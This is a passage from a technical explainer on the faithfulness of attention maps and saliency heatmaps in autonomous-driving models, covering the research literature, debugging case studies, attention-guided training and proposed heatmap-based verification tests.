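2. Group nearby points into clusters, and draw an outline around each one.
3. Set all the pixels inside one outline to zero and run the network again.
4. Keep the region in the map if masking it made the steering less accurate, and remove it otherwise.

The filter removed 62% of the attended regions in the Comma.ai data and 58% in data from a Hyundai research centre. Most of the regions highlighted on the attention maps therefore had no appreciable effect when masked one at a time.

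The exact percentages depend on the threshold at which a change counted as an effect, which Kim and Canny do not give. A stricter threshold would have removed more regions. Masking one region at a time can also miss redundant cues. If either of two lane markings is enough to keep the car in its lane, masking one changes little, and the filter may discard both. Measuring the effect as a loss of accuracy could also remove a region that pulled the steering the wrong way, because masking it would improve the steering. A safety engineer would want to see that region, and could keep it by measuring any change in the steering instead. The filter can remove false highlights, but it never tests regions with low weights, so it cannot find influences missing from the attention map.

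Attention layers don't always produce a readable map. *Attentional Bottleneck* (2020) reports that adding a standard attention layer to ChauffeurNet, a Waymo driving network, produced "vague and verbose attention maps" that did not improve interpretability.

### Maps inside transformers

Kim and Canny's network has one attention layer and one set of weights per frame. Transformers consist largely of attention layers, and each has a separate row of weights for every item it updates. In self-attention, the items all come from the same set, such as the patches of one image. In cross-attention, items from one set take information from another. To read a map, an engineer needs to know what the row belongs to and what the weights in it cover:

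| Network | Each row belongs to | The weights cover |
|---|---|---|
| Steering network with added attention | the current frame | cells of the camera's feature maps |
| Image transformer, self-attention | one patch | all patches of the same image |
| Transformer detector, cross-attention | one candidate object | patches or cells of the image |
| Bird's-eye-view network, cross-attention | one square of ground | cells in several camera images |
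| Planner that fuses camera and lidar | one camera or lidar token | camera and lidar tokens |
| Vision-language-action model | one token, such as a word | image patches and text |

A detector's cross-attention is the easiest to interpret because each row of the attention matrix belongs to one candidate object and forms a heatmap for it over the image. In a bird's-eye-view network, each row shows which camera regions supplied information about one square of ground. That row alone can't explain why the car braked, because the planner may never have used the information about that square.

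TransFuser, a planner tested mainly in the CARLA driving simulator, uses transformer layers to combine a front camera image with a bird's-eye view of lidar data. A camera token's row can be drawn as two heatmaps, one over the camera image and one over the ground. *Interpretable Decision-Making for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Mirzaie and Rosenhahn, 2025) reports that TransFuser and two similar planners, InterFuser and ReasonNet, display attention weights directly to show which tokens influenced a decision most. The white-line example shows how this can go wrong. TCP, the planner that Mirzaie and Rosenhahn build on, computes a new attention map for each future step of its control output, so maps from the same image may differ between steps.

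A transformer produces many attention maps per frame. Each attention layer usually has several heads, which are copies of the computation with their own queries, keys and values. A transformer with 12 layers of 12 heads has 144 sets of attention weights. If the image has 196 patches, each set contains 196 rows of 196 weights, for a total of more than 5.5 million weights per frame. An engineer can nearly always find a map among these that highlights the stop sign.

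### Combining heads and layers

The simplest way to avoid choosing a single head is to average over the heads of one layer, usually the last. But this can hide a specialised head. If one head gives the sign a weight of 0.9 and eleven others give it 0.01 each, the average is only 0.08. Mixed tokens are also a problem in the last layer, as they are for Grad-CAM in transformers.

Attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema proposed in 2020, tries to trace this mixing back to the input. It first averages the heads of each layer into one grid of weights, $A$. Transformer layers also add each token's old content to its new content, and rollout represents this by mixing $A$ half and half with the identity matrix $I$, in which every token draws only on itself. It then multiplies the grids of all $L$ layers together:

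$$\tilde{A}_l = \tfrac{1}{2}A_l + \tfrac{1}{2}I, \qquad R = \tilde{A}_L \cdots \tilde{A}_2\,\tilde{A}_1 .$$

Suppose a final step reads the sign's token with a weight of 0.1 and the white line's token with a weight of 0.9. A map of that step would show almost only the line. Suppose also that in the previous layer, the line's token got 80% of its new information from the sign, while the sign's token did not change. After the half-and-half mixing, 40% of the line's token comes from the sign. The sign's total share is then 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.46, and the line's is 0.54.

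Rollout doesn't use the values, so it has the fault shown in the first example. It also doesn't depend on any particular output, so a detector that reports both a stop sign and a pedestrian from the same tokens would get one map for both.

Chefer and colleagues (2021) addressed this by bringing in gradients. Their method chooses an output score $y$, as Grad-CAM does, and computes its gradient with respect to every attention weight. It multiplies each weight by its gradient, sets negative products to zero, and averages over the heads. It then passes through the layers from first to last and adds up the relevance that each token has received:

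$$\bar{A}_l = \mathrm{mean}_{\text{heads}}\Big[\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\frac{\partial y}{\partial A_l}\odot A_l\Big)\Big], \qquad R \leftarrow R + \bar{A}_l R,$$

where $R$ starts as the identity matrix. A head that gives a patch a large weight now counts for little if changing that weight would hardly alter the score. The gradients also reflect the values, because a weight on an item whose value is near zero has almost no effect. The multi-camera saliency maps described earlier follow the same idea. Such maps are closer to Grad-CAM than to raw attention, and they share the weaknesses that come from using gradients and discarding negative values.

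### The dispute over attention as explanation

Language-model researchers have argued longest about whether raw attention weights explain an output. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, reasoned that faithful weights should agree with other measures of importance, and that very different weights should lead to a different output.

Most of their experiments used a recurrent network, which reads a text word by word in both directions and keeps a running memory. An attention layer then combines the results into one representation, which the network uses to make its prediction. The tasks included judging film reviews, sorting news articles and finding diagnoses in hospital notes.

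For the first test, Jain and Wallace ranked the words of each text by attention weight and compared this ranking with one by gradient and one by how much the output changed when they left a word out. They measured agreement with Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Average agreement with the gradient ranking ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 across the tasks, and with the leave-one-out ranking from 0.05 to 0.44. For a simpler network, which processed each word separately before the attention layer, average agreement with the gradient ranking was higher, from 0.48 to 0.84. They suspect that the recurrent network's rankings agree less because its representation of one word can contain information from all the others, so a weight displayed on "waste" may reflect the rest of the sentence.

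The second test changed only the attention weights and kept the rest of the trained network fixed. Shuffling the weights at random often had little effect on the output, even when most of the weight had been on a few words. A search for weights as different as possible from the originals, but that changed the output by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering), often found very different ones. In one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the new ones highlighted "was", but the network's prediction was the same.

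The earlier example shows how this can happen. With values of 0.1, 3 and 0, the weights 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 give an output of 0.80. Weights of 0, 0.27 and 0.73 give almost the same output, although the sky is now the brightest patch and the sign is dark. The exception was in the hospital notes, where changing the weights did change the prediction when a patient had diabetes, probably because a few specific words indicated the diagnosis.

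Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accept the first set of results but object to the second. A trained network computes its attention weights from the input, using parameters it learned together with its other layers. Jain and Wallace replaced the weights separately for each text, so they did not show that any one network would produce all these alternatives. Wiegreffe and Pinter add that two explanations can both be valid, and that it is easy to find many sets of weights with the same result when a classifier reduces one weight per word, or 179 for a film review of average length, to a single number.

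They proposed four tests of their own:

- **Equal weights.** They retrained the network with every word given the same weight. On one set of news articles, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell only from 0.964 to 0.960. For diabetes it fell from 0.775 to 0.706. Their conclusion about cases like the news articles is that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it".
- **Different random starts.** They trained eight networks that differed only in their random starting values, to see how much attention varies anyway. It was stable for one set of film reviews but varied a good deal for patients without diabetes.
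- **Borrowed weights.** They trained a simple network that sees each word in isolation, and gave it the attention weights of the recurrent network. On longer film reviews it reached an F1 score of 0.905, compared with 0.888 when it learned its own weights and 0.863 with equal weights. The original weights evidently contain useful information about which words matter.
- **A trained adversary.** They trained a complete second network to copy the first one's predictions with attention weights as different as possible. For the same reviews, they found one with an equally good F1 score and a divergence of 0.41, on a scale that ends at 0.69.

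The adversary experiment partly supports Jain and Wallace, since a single network can give nearly the same answers with clearly different attention. But the alternative attention weights were less extreme than those found one text at a time, and they were usually poor guides for the simple network. The simple network's F1 score on the film reviews dropped to 0.700 when it used an adversary's weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that attention can provide a plausible explanation, but that anyone who wants the one faithful explanation should be wary.

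The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Attention weights contain real information about which inputs are useful for a task, but they don't reliably identify what produced a particular output. The second point matters more for the stop-sign detector. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) notes that both sides rely mainly on experiments. *On explaining with attention matrices* (Naim and Asher, 2024) argues that formal proofs against attention as explanation were mistaken. It isolates the part of the weights that affects the output, which it calls efficient attention, and reports that this part has a causal role in language tasks that depend on context. Its defence applies to these corrected weights, but driving papers usually display the raw ones.

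### What carries over to driving

The mixing problem applies most directly to driving networks. Jain and Wallace got their best results when each word was still separate at the attention layer, a condition driving networks rarely meet. Even in Kim and Canny's small network, a cell can contain information from much of the frame, and tokens deep inside a transformer can contain information from all of it. Kim and Canny's filter is also a version of the leave-one-out test, applied to regions instead of words, and it similarly showed that many highly weighted regions could be removed without much effect.

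The experiments with substituted weights apply less directly to Kim and Canny's network. That network also reduces many weights to one number, computing a single curvature from 200 cells. But it keeps the weighted cells separate, so moving weight from one cell to another does not simply cancel out in a sum, as it does in the small example. Finding out how much the steering depends on the weights would take a direct test.

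They trained the network with three strengths of a penalty that encourages attention to cover more of the image over time. Stronger penalties gave broader maps, yet the networks steered about equally well, with average errors of 2.52, 2.56 and 2.44 degrees on the Comma.ai data. Each map could still be faithful to its own network, but the comparison suggests that good steering is no evidence of this and that a neat map may partly reflect a training penalty.

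Kim and Canny compared their network with one that had the same memory but no attention. On the Hyundai data, attention reduced the error from 1.57 degrees to 1.25 or less. On the Udacity data, collected mostly on residential roads with many turns, attention did not reduce the error of 4.15 degrees. By Wiegreffe and Pinter's reasoning, the attention maps from the Hyundai data deserve more interest than those from the Udacity data. Kim and Canny's comparison only approximates the equal-weights test, because removing an attention layer is not the same as fixing its weights to be equal.

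### Attention maps in vision-language-action models

When a model explains its driving in words, each word can have its own attention map. Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues (2018) trained a system to write explanations and tied the image regions used for the text to those used by the driving controller. Without this link, the text could be based on a part of the scene that didn't affect the driving. In one of their examples, the explanation is that the car is driving forward because there are no other cars in its lane. A heatmap can highlight the empty lane, but it can't show that the absence of cars was the reason.

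An attention map can highlight the right region but leave the reason for a decision unclear. *Reason induced visual attention for explainable autonomous driving* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a map for the decision "cannot turn left" that is bright to the left of the car, where there are other vehicles and a solid double line. Either would rule out the turn. The paper's model therefore generates the reasons first, with a separate map for each word, and a simple rule derives the decision from those reasons.

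The attention map for an individual word may be bright even though the image had almost no influence on that word. Chen and colleagues' model includes a gate that can reduce the visual information reaching the text generator, since words such as "is" and "the" follow from grammar. Softmax still produces a full set of attention weights for these words, even when the gate is nearly closed.

Recent models have more complex attention, but their published evaluations rarely test whether the maps are faithful. *Vision-Language Fusion for Real-Time Autonomous Driving* (Patapati, Srinivasan and Ambati, 2025) describes XYZ-Drive, a model that takes a camera image, an overhead map and the next waypoint, and outputs steering, speed and a written reason. The model converts the waypoint into eight text tokens. Each token has a query, and the keys and values come from 256 image patches and the overhead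 map. The attention map therefore has eight rows, and each row divides its weight between the camera image and the overhead map. If the attention shown over the camera image is dim, that may mean only that most of the weight went to the overhead map.

The training objective does not require the network to identify the parts of the scene that help it reach the waypoint, although Patapati and colleagues say that this design forces it to. The objective penalises wrong or jerky control and predicted collisions, and a network can keep all these penalties low even if its attention weights are misleading. The waypoint tokens also pass through a large language model, whose own attention layers mix them further before the steering command is produced.

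They did test whether the attention layer is useful. When they replaced it with simple concatenation of the tokens, the success rate fell from 95% to 92%. The benchmark has at most 600 test episodes, so the difference is at most 18 episodes, and they report no margin of error for the comparison. Like the equal-weights test, this checks whether the network needs its attention, but even clear evidence that it does would not show that the maps are faithful. To test faithfulness, one could mask the patches with the largest weights, separately mask the same number of randomly chosen patches, and compare the changes in steering.

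The written reason may also differ from what caused the action. Patapati and colleagues argue that producing the action and the reason in the same pass through the network prevents this. But the steering comes from one token and the text starts from another, so the network could steer in response to a parked van and write about a traffic light. A separate collision monitor can also override the steering command, in which case the attention map and the text may both describe an action that the car did not take.

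Other recent evaluations measure something close to plausibility. Mirzaie and Rosenhahn add a training objective that encourages a planner's feature maps to respond to different parts of the image, and they display these responses much like attention maps. They measure how well the bright areas overlap with reference regions, such as known objects, and how strongly the amount of highlighting correlates with the control signals. Overlap shows that a map looks sensible. The correlation is better evidence because it involves the model's output, but a car ahead could cause both the highlighting and the braking even if the highlighted features did not trigger the braking.

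Hosseini Azad and colleagues propose a Joint F1 score, which gives credit only when a model predicts both the right action and a right reason for it. Their network computes the action first and then uses it to predict the reason. This ensures that the reason is predicted with information about the action, but it also lets the network learn which reasons people usually give for each action. If people most often explain stopping by a red light, "red light" is a good guess whenever the car stops, regardless of what led the network to that action. The score compares the predicted reasons with human labels, so it would count that guess as correct whenever the light was red.

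## How do developers use heatmaps while building a driving model?

During development, a heatmap only has to suggest what might be wrong. If it suggests that a model relies on the wrong cue, developers change the training data, retrain the model and count its errors again to see whether the change worked. Some developers also train the model to produce sensible heatmaps. This can improve the driving, but it makes the heatmaps much weaker evidence of what the model relies on.

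### Debugging a stop-sign detector

Suppose the stop-sign detector misses some signs in the development images. The developers could proceed as follows:

1. Collect the missed signs, counting each sign once however many frames it appears in. Most of them turn out to hang on walls or temporary stands.
2. Compute heatmaps for the missed signs and for similar signs that the detector found. For the signs it found, the brightest area is on the pole below the sign.
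3. Form a hypothesis about the cue. Nearly all the signs in the training images stood on poles, so the detector may have learned to rely on the pole.
4. Change the data by adding images of signs without poles and poles without signs.
5. Retrain the detector and test it on new images of both kinds.

The developers should check the hypothesis before collecting new images. They should look at close frames first, because in distant frames the sign and the pole may share a cell of the heatmap. At 15 metres, with the camera from the earlier examples, the sign is 50 pixels wide and two metres of pole below it are 133 pixels tall, which is enough to separate them at a stride of 32 pixels.

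Developers can then edit the image. If painting over the pole lowers the stop-sign score from 0.9 to 0.4, the detector depends heavily on the pole. If painting over the sign instead leaves a score of 0.7, the pole is nearly enough by itself, and the detector may break SR2 by reporting stop signs at bare poles. Edited images look unnatural, so photographs of real bare poles are a useful second check. The detector can reasonably use a pole as supporting evidence for a distant sign, but it is faulty if it needs the pole or reports a sign from the pole alone.

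Developers should report the final test results separately for signs with and without poles. Suppose 95% of the test signs stand on poles, and the detector finds 96% of those but only 70% of the others. If retraining raises the 70% to 91% and changes nothing else, the overall detection rate rises only from 94.7% to 95.8%, even though the detector now misses 9% of the signs without poles instead of 30%.

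The heatmaps and these figures may not improve together. If the heat moves to the sign but the detector still finds only 70% of the signs without poles, the repair has failed. Any additional data might have reduced the errors, so to learn whether the heatmaps helped, the developers would also need to retrain a second copy of the detector with the same number of extra images, chosen without using heatmaps.

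### Fewer false alarms in a bus-charger detector

*Data-efficient and explainable machine learning in visual perception for autonomous vehicles* (Nowak, 2024) describes a complete debugging loop, with measured results, for a system that helps drivers of electric city buses dock at charging stations. Nowak and three colleagues first published the work in *How to Improve Object Detection in a Driver Assistance System* (2019). They had no public dataset of charging stations, so they trained a Faster R-CNN detector on 2,000 images from a university campus and 1,000 from the production site of the bus maker Solaris.

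Nowak calls the heatmaps attention maps, but they come from ordinary convolutional layers. The first stage of Faster R-CNN has 512 feature maps $M_j$. In each cell, it uses them to score 12 box shapes as possible objects, with a trained weight $P_{ji}$ for feature $j$ and box shape $i$. Nowak takes each feature's highest weight across the 12 shapes and adds up the weighted feature maps:

$$R_j = \max_i P_{ji}, \qquad H = \sum_j R_j M_j .$$

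Like CAM, this heatmap uses trained weights instead of gradients. But taking the maximum weight for each feature can combine weights from different box shapes. Suppose two features both have the value 1 in some cell. Tall boxes give them weights of 2 and 0, and wide boxes give them 0 and 2. Each shape scores 2, but the heatmap shows 4. Because the heatmap can be bright where no single box has a high score, it is a poor guide to any one detection, but it may help developers find areas that could cause false alarms later.

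In one image, the heatmap highlighted a glass building front and a bus, where the detector had made false detections. In another, the detector found the charger correctly, but the heatmap also highlighted a crowd and a bus. The second image was more informative because a list of errors would not have included it. Nowak concluded that buses, cars and people shared small visual features with chargers and were too rare in the training data.

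To fix this, Nowak added images of buses, cars and people with no charger in them to the training data. He tried 50, 200 and 1,000 such images, half showing vehicles and half people. He tested the detectors on a sequence of 4,541 street images from KITTI, a public driving dataset. The sequence contains no bus chargers. The original detector produced 8,487 false detections, nearly two per image. The detector trained with 1,000 extra images produced 207, about one in every 22 images.

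The KITTI sequence has no chargers, so it can't show how many real chargers the retrained detector missed. A detector that never reported anything would have had no false alarms. Nowak found some images in which the detector trained with 50 extra images detected the charger and the one trained with 1,000 did not, although that detector's heatmaps were bright in the right place. One possible reason is that the heatmap covers only the detector's first stage, and the second stage may have rejected the correct region. Adding only a few extra images generally made the detector worse than adding none.

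The detector's confidence scores also improved. In one image, the original detector drew two boxes around the same charger, a good one and a rough one, with confidences of 93% and 95%. After retraining, the good box scored 96% and the rough one 55%, so a simple threshold could remove the rough box.

The extra images greatly reduced false alarms on KITTI, but it is unclear how much of this was due to the heatmaps, because Nowak did not compare the chosen images with a random selection or with images chosen from the list of false detections alone. A developer who saw thousands of false boxes on cars and people would have thought of the same repair without the heatmaps. The heatmaps probably helped most where the detection was correct but the heatmap also highlighted other objects.

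### Heatmaps that accompany other work

In some published cases, something other than the heatmaps improved the model. *Improving Semantic Segmentation Under Hazy Weather for Autonomous Vehicles* (Saravanarajan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) studies networks that label every pixel. Networks trained on clear images make more false identifications in haze. The paper's system sorts images by haze level (clear, slight, moderate or heavy) and cleans only those that are too hazy before segmentation. The researchers tested it on images with artificial haze and inspected the network before and after the cleaning.

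Kuznietsov and colleagues add that the inspection used Grad-CAM at four layers of the network, on a set of street scenes called CamVid. Two were in the encoder, which compresses the image into features, and one was in the decoder, which expands these features back into pixel labels. The fourth was the last layer. By comparing the layers, a developer can look for where haze disrupts the features for a car or a road edge. Saravanarajan and colleagues report better overlap between predicted and true regions than with earlier dehazing methods. The improvement came from the dehazing, and the system would have scored the same without the heatmaps.

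Other tools help developers find patterns across many failures. Kuznietsov and colleagues describe a framework by Wang and colleagues for studying failures in 3D object detection on KITTI. It combines large-scale information about space and time with Grad-CAM heatmaps and other views of the network's features to explain groups of cases instead of single frames. For example, if the heatmaps for forty missed cars on similar bends all highlight a guardrail, this is less likely to be a coincidence than in a single case, and the developer has a hypothesis to test.

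Labels for the content of each image make this kind of grouping easier. ScrutinAI, a tool by Haedecke and colleagues covered in the same review, can use information such as which parts of a pedestrian's body are visible. A developer could then check whether a detector fails mainly when a parked car hides people's legs. Kuznietsov and colleagues present both tools as aids to diagnosis, so neither should count as evidence that heatmaps led to a better model.

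Some papers only display heatmaps of a finished model. Kolekar and colleagues applied Grad-CAM to a segmentation network for Indian roads, where lane edges are often unclear and traffic is more varied than in most datasets. After training, they produced a heatmap for each class, such as drivable road or vehicles. They did not use the heatmaps to change the network, so its accuracy is not evidence that the heatmaps are useful.

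*XAI-Interpreter* (2025) applies Grad-CAM to a Faster R-CNN detector that processes front and rear camera images in the CARLA simulator. It also gives each nearby road user an attention score between 0 and 1, based on its size, speed, position and orientation relative to the car. The abstract describes these scores as each object's influence on the vehicle's behaviour and proposes them as inputs for planning and control. A heatmap for the detector can help explain why it reported an object, but not why the car braked. The attention score is calculated from the object's properties, so it may be high for a vehicle that the planner ignored. The abstract does not mention any reduction in errors.

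Displays like these may also add little to what the output already shows. Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2023) observe in *Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection* that heatmaps for detectors and segmentation networks typically resemble the predicted box or mask. For example, a heatmap for "drivable road" may cover the road. A developer needs a difference to explain, such as heat on the poles of signs that the detector found, or heat on a crowd when the target was a charger.

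### Training a driving model to attend to chosen objects

Developers can include the heatmap in the training objective instead of inspecting heatmaps and changing the data. Porres, Xiao and colleagues (2024) did this in *Guiding Attention in End-to-End Driving Models* with CIL++, a network that learns to imitate an expert driver. It takes images from three cameras, the car's speed and a navigation command, and outputs steering and acceleration. Porres and colleagues had found its ordinary attention maps hard to read even when it drove perfectly.

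For every training frame, they made a mask of the objects that a driver should watch. The simulator supplied the positions of vehicles, pedestrians, traffic lights, signs, lane markings and road borders. They shrank the masks to the size of the network's feature maps and scaled them so that all the values added up to 1. They then took the attention weights of the last transformer layer and averaged them over its four heads and over all the rows, which gave one weight per image cell. The training loss, the number that training tries to make as small as possible, combined two parts:

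$$L = L_{\text{drive}} + w\,L_{\text{mask}}, \qquad L_{\text{mask}} = \sum_j M_j \log\frac{M_j}{\bar{A}_j}.$$

$L_{\text{drive}}$, the action loss, measures how much the model's steering and acceleration differ from the expert's. $L_{\text{mask}}$ is the attention loss, and $w$ is its weight. $M_j$ is the mask's value in cell $j$, and $\bar{A}_j$ is the average attention there. The formula leaves out a small constant that prevents division by zero.

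Suppose there are three cells, with a mask of 0.5, 0.5 and 0. If the attention weights are 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5, the attention loss is 0.5 log(0.5/0.4) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.1) ≈ 0.92. If the weights match the mask, the loss is zero. The third cell adds nothing to the sum directly, but attention weights must add up to 1, so any weight outside the mask leaves less for the cells inside it and raises the loss.

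Porres and colleagues gave the attention loss ten times the weight of the action loss and tested the models in CARLA, in weather that the training data had not included:

| Training data | Measure | Ordinary training | With attention loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | routes completed successfully | 16% | 65% |
| 14 hours | routes completed successfully | 41% | 79% |
| 14 hours | infraction score (1 = none) | 0.77 | 0.92 |
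| 55 hours | routes completed successfully | 70% | 73% |
| 55 hours | infraction score (1 = none) | 0.51 | 0.70 |

The 4-hour and 14-hour models drove in a town that was also absent from their training data. The 55-hour models had a different, more complex test, so only models trained on the same amount of data can be meaningfully compared.

The attention loss helped most when data were scarce. With 55 hours of data, infractions still fell considerably, but the three-point rise in completed routes was smaller than the variation between repeated driving tests. The repeated tests varied the other traffic, so they don't show how much retraining the models would change the results.

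The masks also show where the important objects are, and the network might benefit from this information in any form. Porres and colleagues tried two other ways of using masks with the 14-hour data. Adding the mask to the camera image as an extra channel gave a success rate of 42%, and multiplying the image by the mask gave 66%. Both methods need a mask while driving, whereas the attention loss needs one only during training. Another useful comparison would be with a network that learns to predict the mask as an additional output, with no constraint on its attention. If it drove as well as the network trained with the attention loss, the extra labels would explain the gain.

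Exact masks are available in a simulator but not on real roads, so Porres and colleagues distorted the masks to imitate the errors of a segmentation network. The success rate with 14 hours of data fell from 79% to 71%, still far above 41%. This is encouraging, but they have not yet tested the method on real driving data.

The choice of mask also affects what the model learns. Porres and colleagues included only objects within 20 metres in towns with single-lane roads, and within 40 metres in towns with several lanes. SR1 requires the stop-sign detector to find signs between 40 and 80 metres away, but these limits would discourage attention to them. Large objects take up more of the mask, so a nearby parked lorry could receive far more of the target attention than a small traffic light.

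### Penalties on gradients and feature maps

A developer can apply a similar penalty to gradients. For a stop-sign score $y$, image pixels $x_{ij}$ and a mask $M_{ij}$ that is 1 on the sign and 0 elsewhere, a simple version is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda\sum_{i,j}(1-M_{ij})\Big(\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_{ij}}\Big)^2 .$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}$ is the detector's ordinary loss, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The extra term is large if small changes outside the sign would change the score. It slows training because the software has to work out how each network weight affects the gradients. It also restricts only small changes, so removing the whole pole could still lower the score sharply even if the gradient on the pole is near zero. If $\lambda$ is too high, the detector may also lose useful context, such as the road layout around a distant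 sign.

The diversity loss that Mirzaie and Rosenhahn add to the training of the planner TCP needs no object masks. For each feature map $l$, they apply softmax across its cells and scale the result by the map's average activation relative to that of the most active map. With $\hat{s}^{\,l}_{ij}$ as the result, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{div}} = -\sum_{i,j}\max_l \hat{s}^{\,l}_{ij}.$$

Suppose two equally active feature maps have two cells each. If both maps have values of 0.9 and 0.1, the larger values at each cell add up to 1 and the loss is −1. If the second map has 0.1 and 0.9 instead, they add up to 1.8 and the loss is −1.8. Training therefore favours maps that concentrate on different cells.

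Mirzaie and Rosenhahn report that their version of TCP has fewer infractions in CARLA than the original and produces more localised feature maps. They say the better interpretability correlates with the reduction in infractions, but the loss could have caused both by giving the network a richer set of features. The loss also does not distinguish a pedestrian from a shadow, so separate, compact feature maps may still respond to irrelevant things.

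### Why a trained heatmap is no longer independent evidence

Before Porres and colleagues added the attention loss, a heatmap that covered a pedestrian would have been weak evidence that the model had learned to use pedestrians. Such a heatmap was to be expected afterwards, because the training penalised the map for covering anything else. In one of their examples, the ordinary and retrained models both brake correctly for a pedestrian, but only the retrained model has a readable attention map. The clearer map results from the training and doesn't prove that the retrained model had better reasons for braking.

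The network could also satisfy the attention loss and still rely on the background. The loss applies to the last layer's attention weights averaged over several hundred rows, so a few rows could put all their weight on the background without changing the average much. Earlier layers may also have mixed background information into the tokens for cars and signs. Transformer layers carry over each token's old content, and CIL++ averages all the tokens, including those for background cells, before it computes the steering. A patch of sky can therefore influence the steering even if its attention weight is zero.

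The same problem arises with a gradient penalty. If developers train the stop-sign detector to have small gradients outside the sign, a Grad-CAM heatmap centred on the sign mainly confirms that the penalty worked. With the diversity loss, neat and separate feature maps are no longer informative, but their overlap with real objects is somewhat better evidence because the loss has no term for objects.

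If a model was trained to attend to pedestrians but its heatmap is still dark over people in wheelchairs, its developers have good reason to investigate. A bright heatmap there would be much less informative, because the model was trained to produce one. To find out whether the model uses the regions it highlights, the developers need a test that the training did not target, such as removing the background from new images and measuring how much the steering changes.

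## How can a heatmap be turned into a verification test?

Two engineers may interpret the same heatmap differently, but a verification test has to give the same result whoever runs it. The test therefore needs a number computed from the heatmap, a pass threshold, a sample of images chosen in advance, and a stated consequence of failing. For the stop-sign detector, the test could require that at least half of the heat lie inside the sign's box for at least 95% of correctly detected signs. A model that fails would go back to its developers.

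Each sign should count once in the sample, because successive frames of the same sign are too alike to count separately. To show with 95% confidence that at least 95% of signs would pass, the engineer needs to test 59 signs without a failure. A detector with a true pass rate of 95% would pass all 59 less than 5% of the time, since 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048.

The test also has to specify which layer and output score to use, since either choice can change the heatmap. It needs a rule for empty heatmaps, because ReLU sometimes leaves no heat and the share of heat inside the box is then zero divided by zero. It also needs a rule for choosing a candidate box when the detector misses a traffic sign, or the test will leave that sign out.

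### Four ways to score a heatmap

Suppose a heatmap has three rows of four cells, and the sign's box covers the middle two cells of the top two rows:

$$\begin{pmatrix}0&3&2&0\\0&1&1&0\\0&2&1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The box contains 7 of the 10 units of heat, and the other 3 are on the pole below. Four common measures give these results:

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of heat inside the box | 7/10 | 0.7 |
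| Peak inside the box | the highest value, 3, is in the box | yes |
| Overlap after thresholding | keep cells with at least half the peak value, then divide the area shared with the box by the area covered by either: 2/5 | 0.4 |
| Distance from a reference map | scale both maps to add up to 1, add up the absolute differences, and halve the total | depends on the reference |

Suppose the reference map has 3, 3, 2 and 2 units of heat in the box's four cells and none elsewhere. The distance between the two maps is then 0.3, on a scale from 0 for identical maps to 1 for maps with no heat in common.

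With a threshold of 0.5, this heatmap passes if the test measures the share of heat but fails if it measures overlap. An engineer who chose the measure after seeing the results could therefore choose whether the heatmap passes.

The size of the object also affects the score. If a lorry fills 60% of the image, a heatmap spread evenly over the frame scores 0.6 and passes. At 80 metres, the stop sign is about 9 pixels wide. If all the heat is in one cell 32 pixels across, the sign covers at most 8% of that cell, so even the best possible heatmap from this layer fails. The engineer could count every cell that the box touches as inside, but a cell that size may also contain the white line on the road. A fair test needs finer feature maps for distant signs, or a distance beyond which it gives no result.

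### Sound detections that fail and shortcuts that pass

Suppose the detector finds a distant stop sign correctly, and the heatmap has 4 units on the sign and 6 on the pole and the junction behind it. The score is 0.4, so the detection fails the test. The detector may still be sound, since it can reasonably use the pole as supporting evidence. Enlarging the box to include the pole would let this detection pass, but also one from a detector that had learned to look only for poles.

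Suppose another detector has learned to report any red patch of about the right size beside the road. On a real stop sign, the red is on the sign, so the heatmap might have 9 of its 10 units inside the box. The detector would pass with 0.9, but it would also report red advertisements, which would violate SR2, the requirement on false alarms. The box test checks only where the evidence was, so it can't show whether the detector used the colour, the octagon or the lettering. Raising the threshold wouldn't catch this shortcut, and it would reject more of the sound detections that use context.

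### A proposed test for an underpass camera

In their underpass study, Borg and colleagues propose adding a box test to the automated pipeline that takes a model from data collection to deployment. Their classifier, a reduced VGG-16 with four convolutional layers and about 3.3 million trainable parameters, sorted images from a fixed camera into pedestrians, dog walkers, cyclists and empty scenes. The labelled images included 904 pedestrians but only 180 dog walkers and 253 cyclists. The classifier was right on 80% of 110 daytime test images.

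Some of the heatmaps looked suspicious. For a correctly classified cyclist, the brightest area was around the front wheel, but the opposite wall and a top corner of the image also showed heat. In a night image, which was outside the intended operating conditions, the classifier labelled a pedestrian as a cyclist with 93% confidence, and the heat ran along the kerb. Borg and colleagues checked the training images and found several with a distant cyclist and a dark puddle along the kerb. They suggest that the classifier had learned to associate the puddle with cyclists and mistook a sharp night-time shadow for water. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by editing out the shadow or retraining without the puddles.

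They also averaged the heatmaps over the whole test set. The average showed heat high up on the left wall and in the top right corner, where they found nothing relevant in the training images. Averaging works here because the camera never moves, so each pixel always shows the same part of the underpass. In images from a moving car, the same pixel might show a wall, a tree or a pedestrian.

The researchers built the software that produces the single and averaged heatmaps, but they only proposed the automatic test. They illustrate it with an image of a pedestrian whom the classifier labelled correctly with 98.9% confidence, although the heat lay outside the box around the person. They think this image should fail. They suggest using the size of the box to set the tolerance, or an exact outline of the person for the most precise models. They did not set a threshold or measure how often the test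 would reject a sound classification or accept a faulty one. A box test also can't check the "empty" class, because there is no object to draw a box around.

### Monitors that compare heatmaps while driving

*Insufficiency-Driven DNN Error Detection in the Context of SOTIF* (Hacker and Seewig, 2023) studies how to detect a neural network's errors in traffic sign recognition, starting from weaknesses such as limited robustness. SOTIF, the safety of the intended functionality, concerns hazards caused by a system's limitations even when nothing has broken. The images a car records on the road have no labelled boxes, so a heatmap monitor for this task would have to compare the current heatmap with something stored in advance, such as a reference occlusion map for each type of sign.

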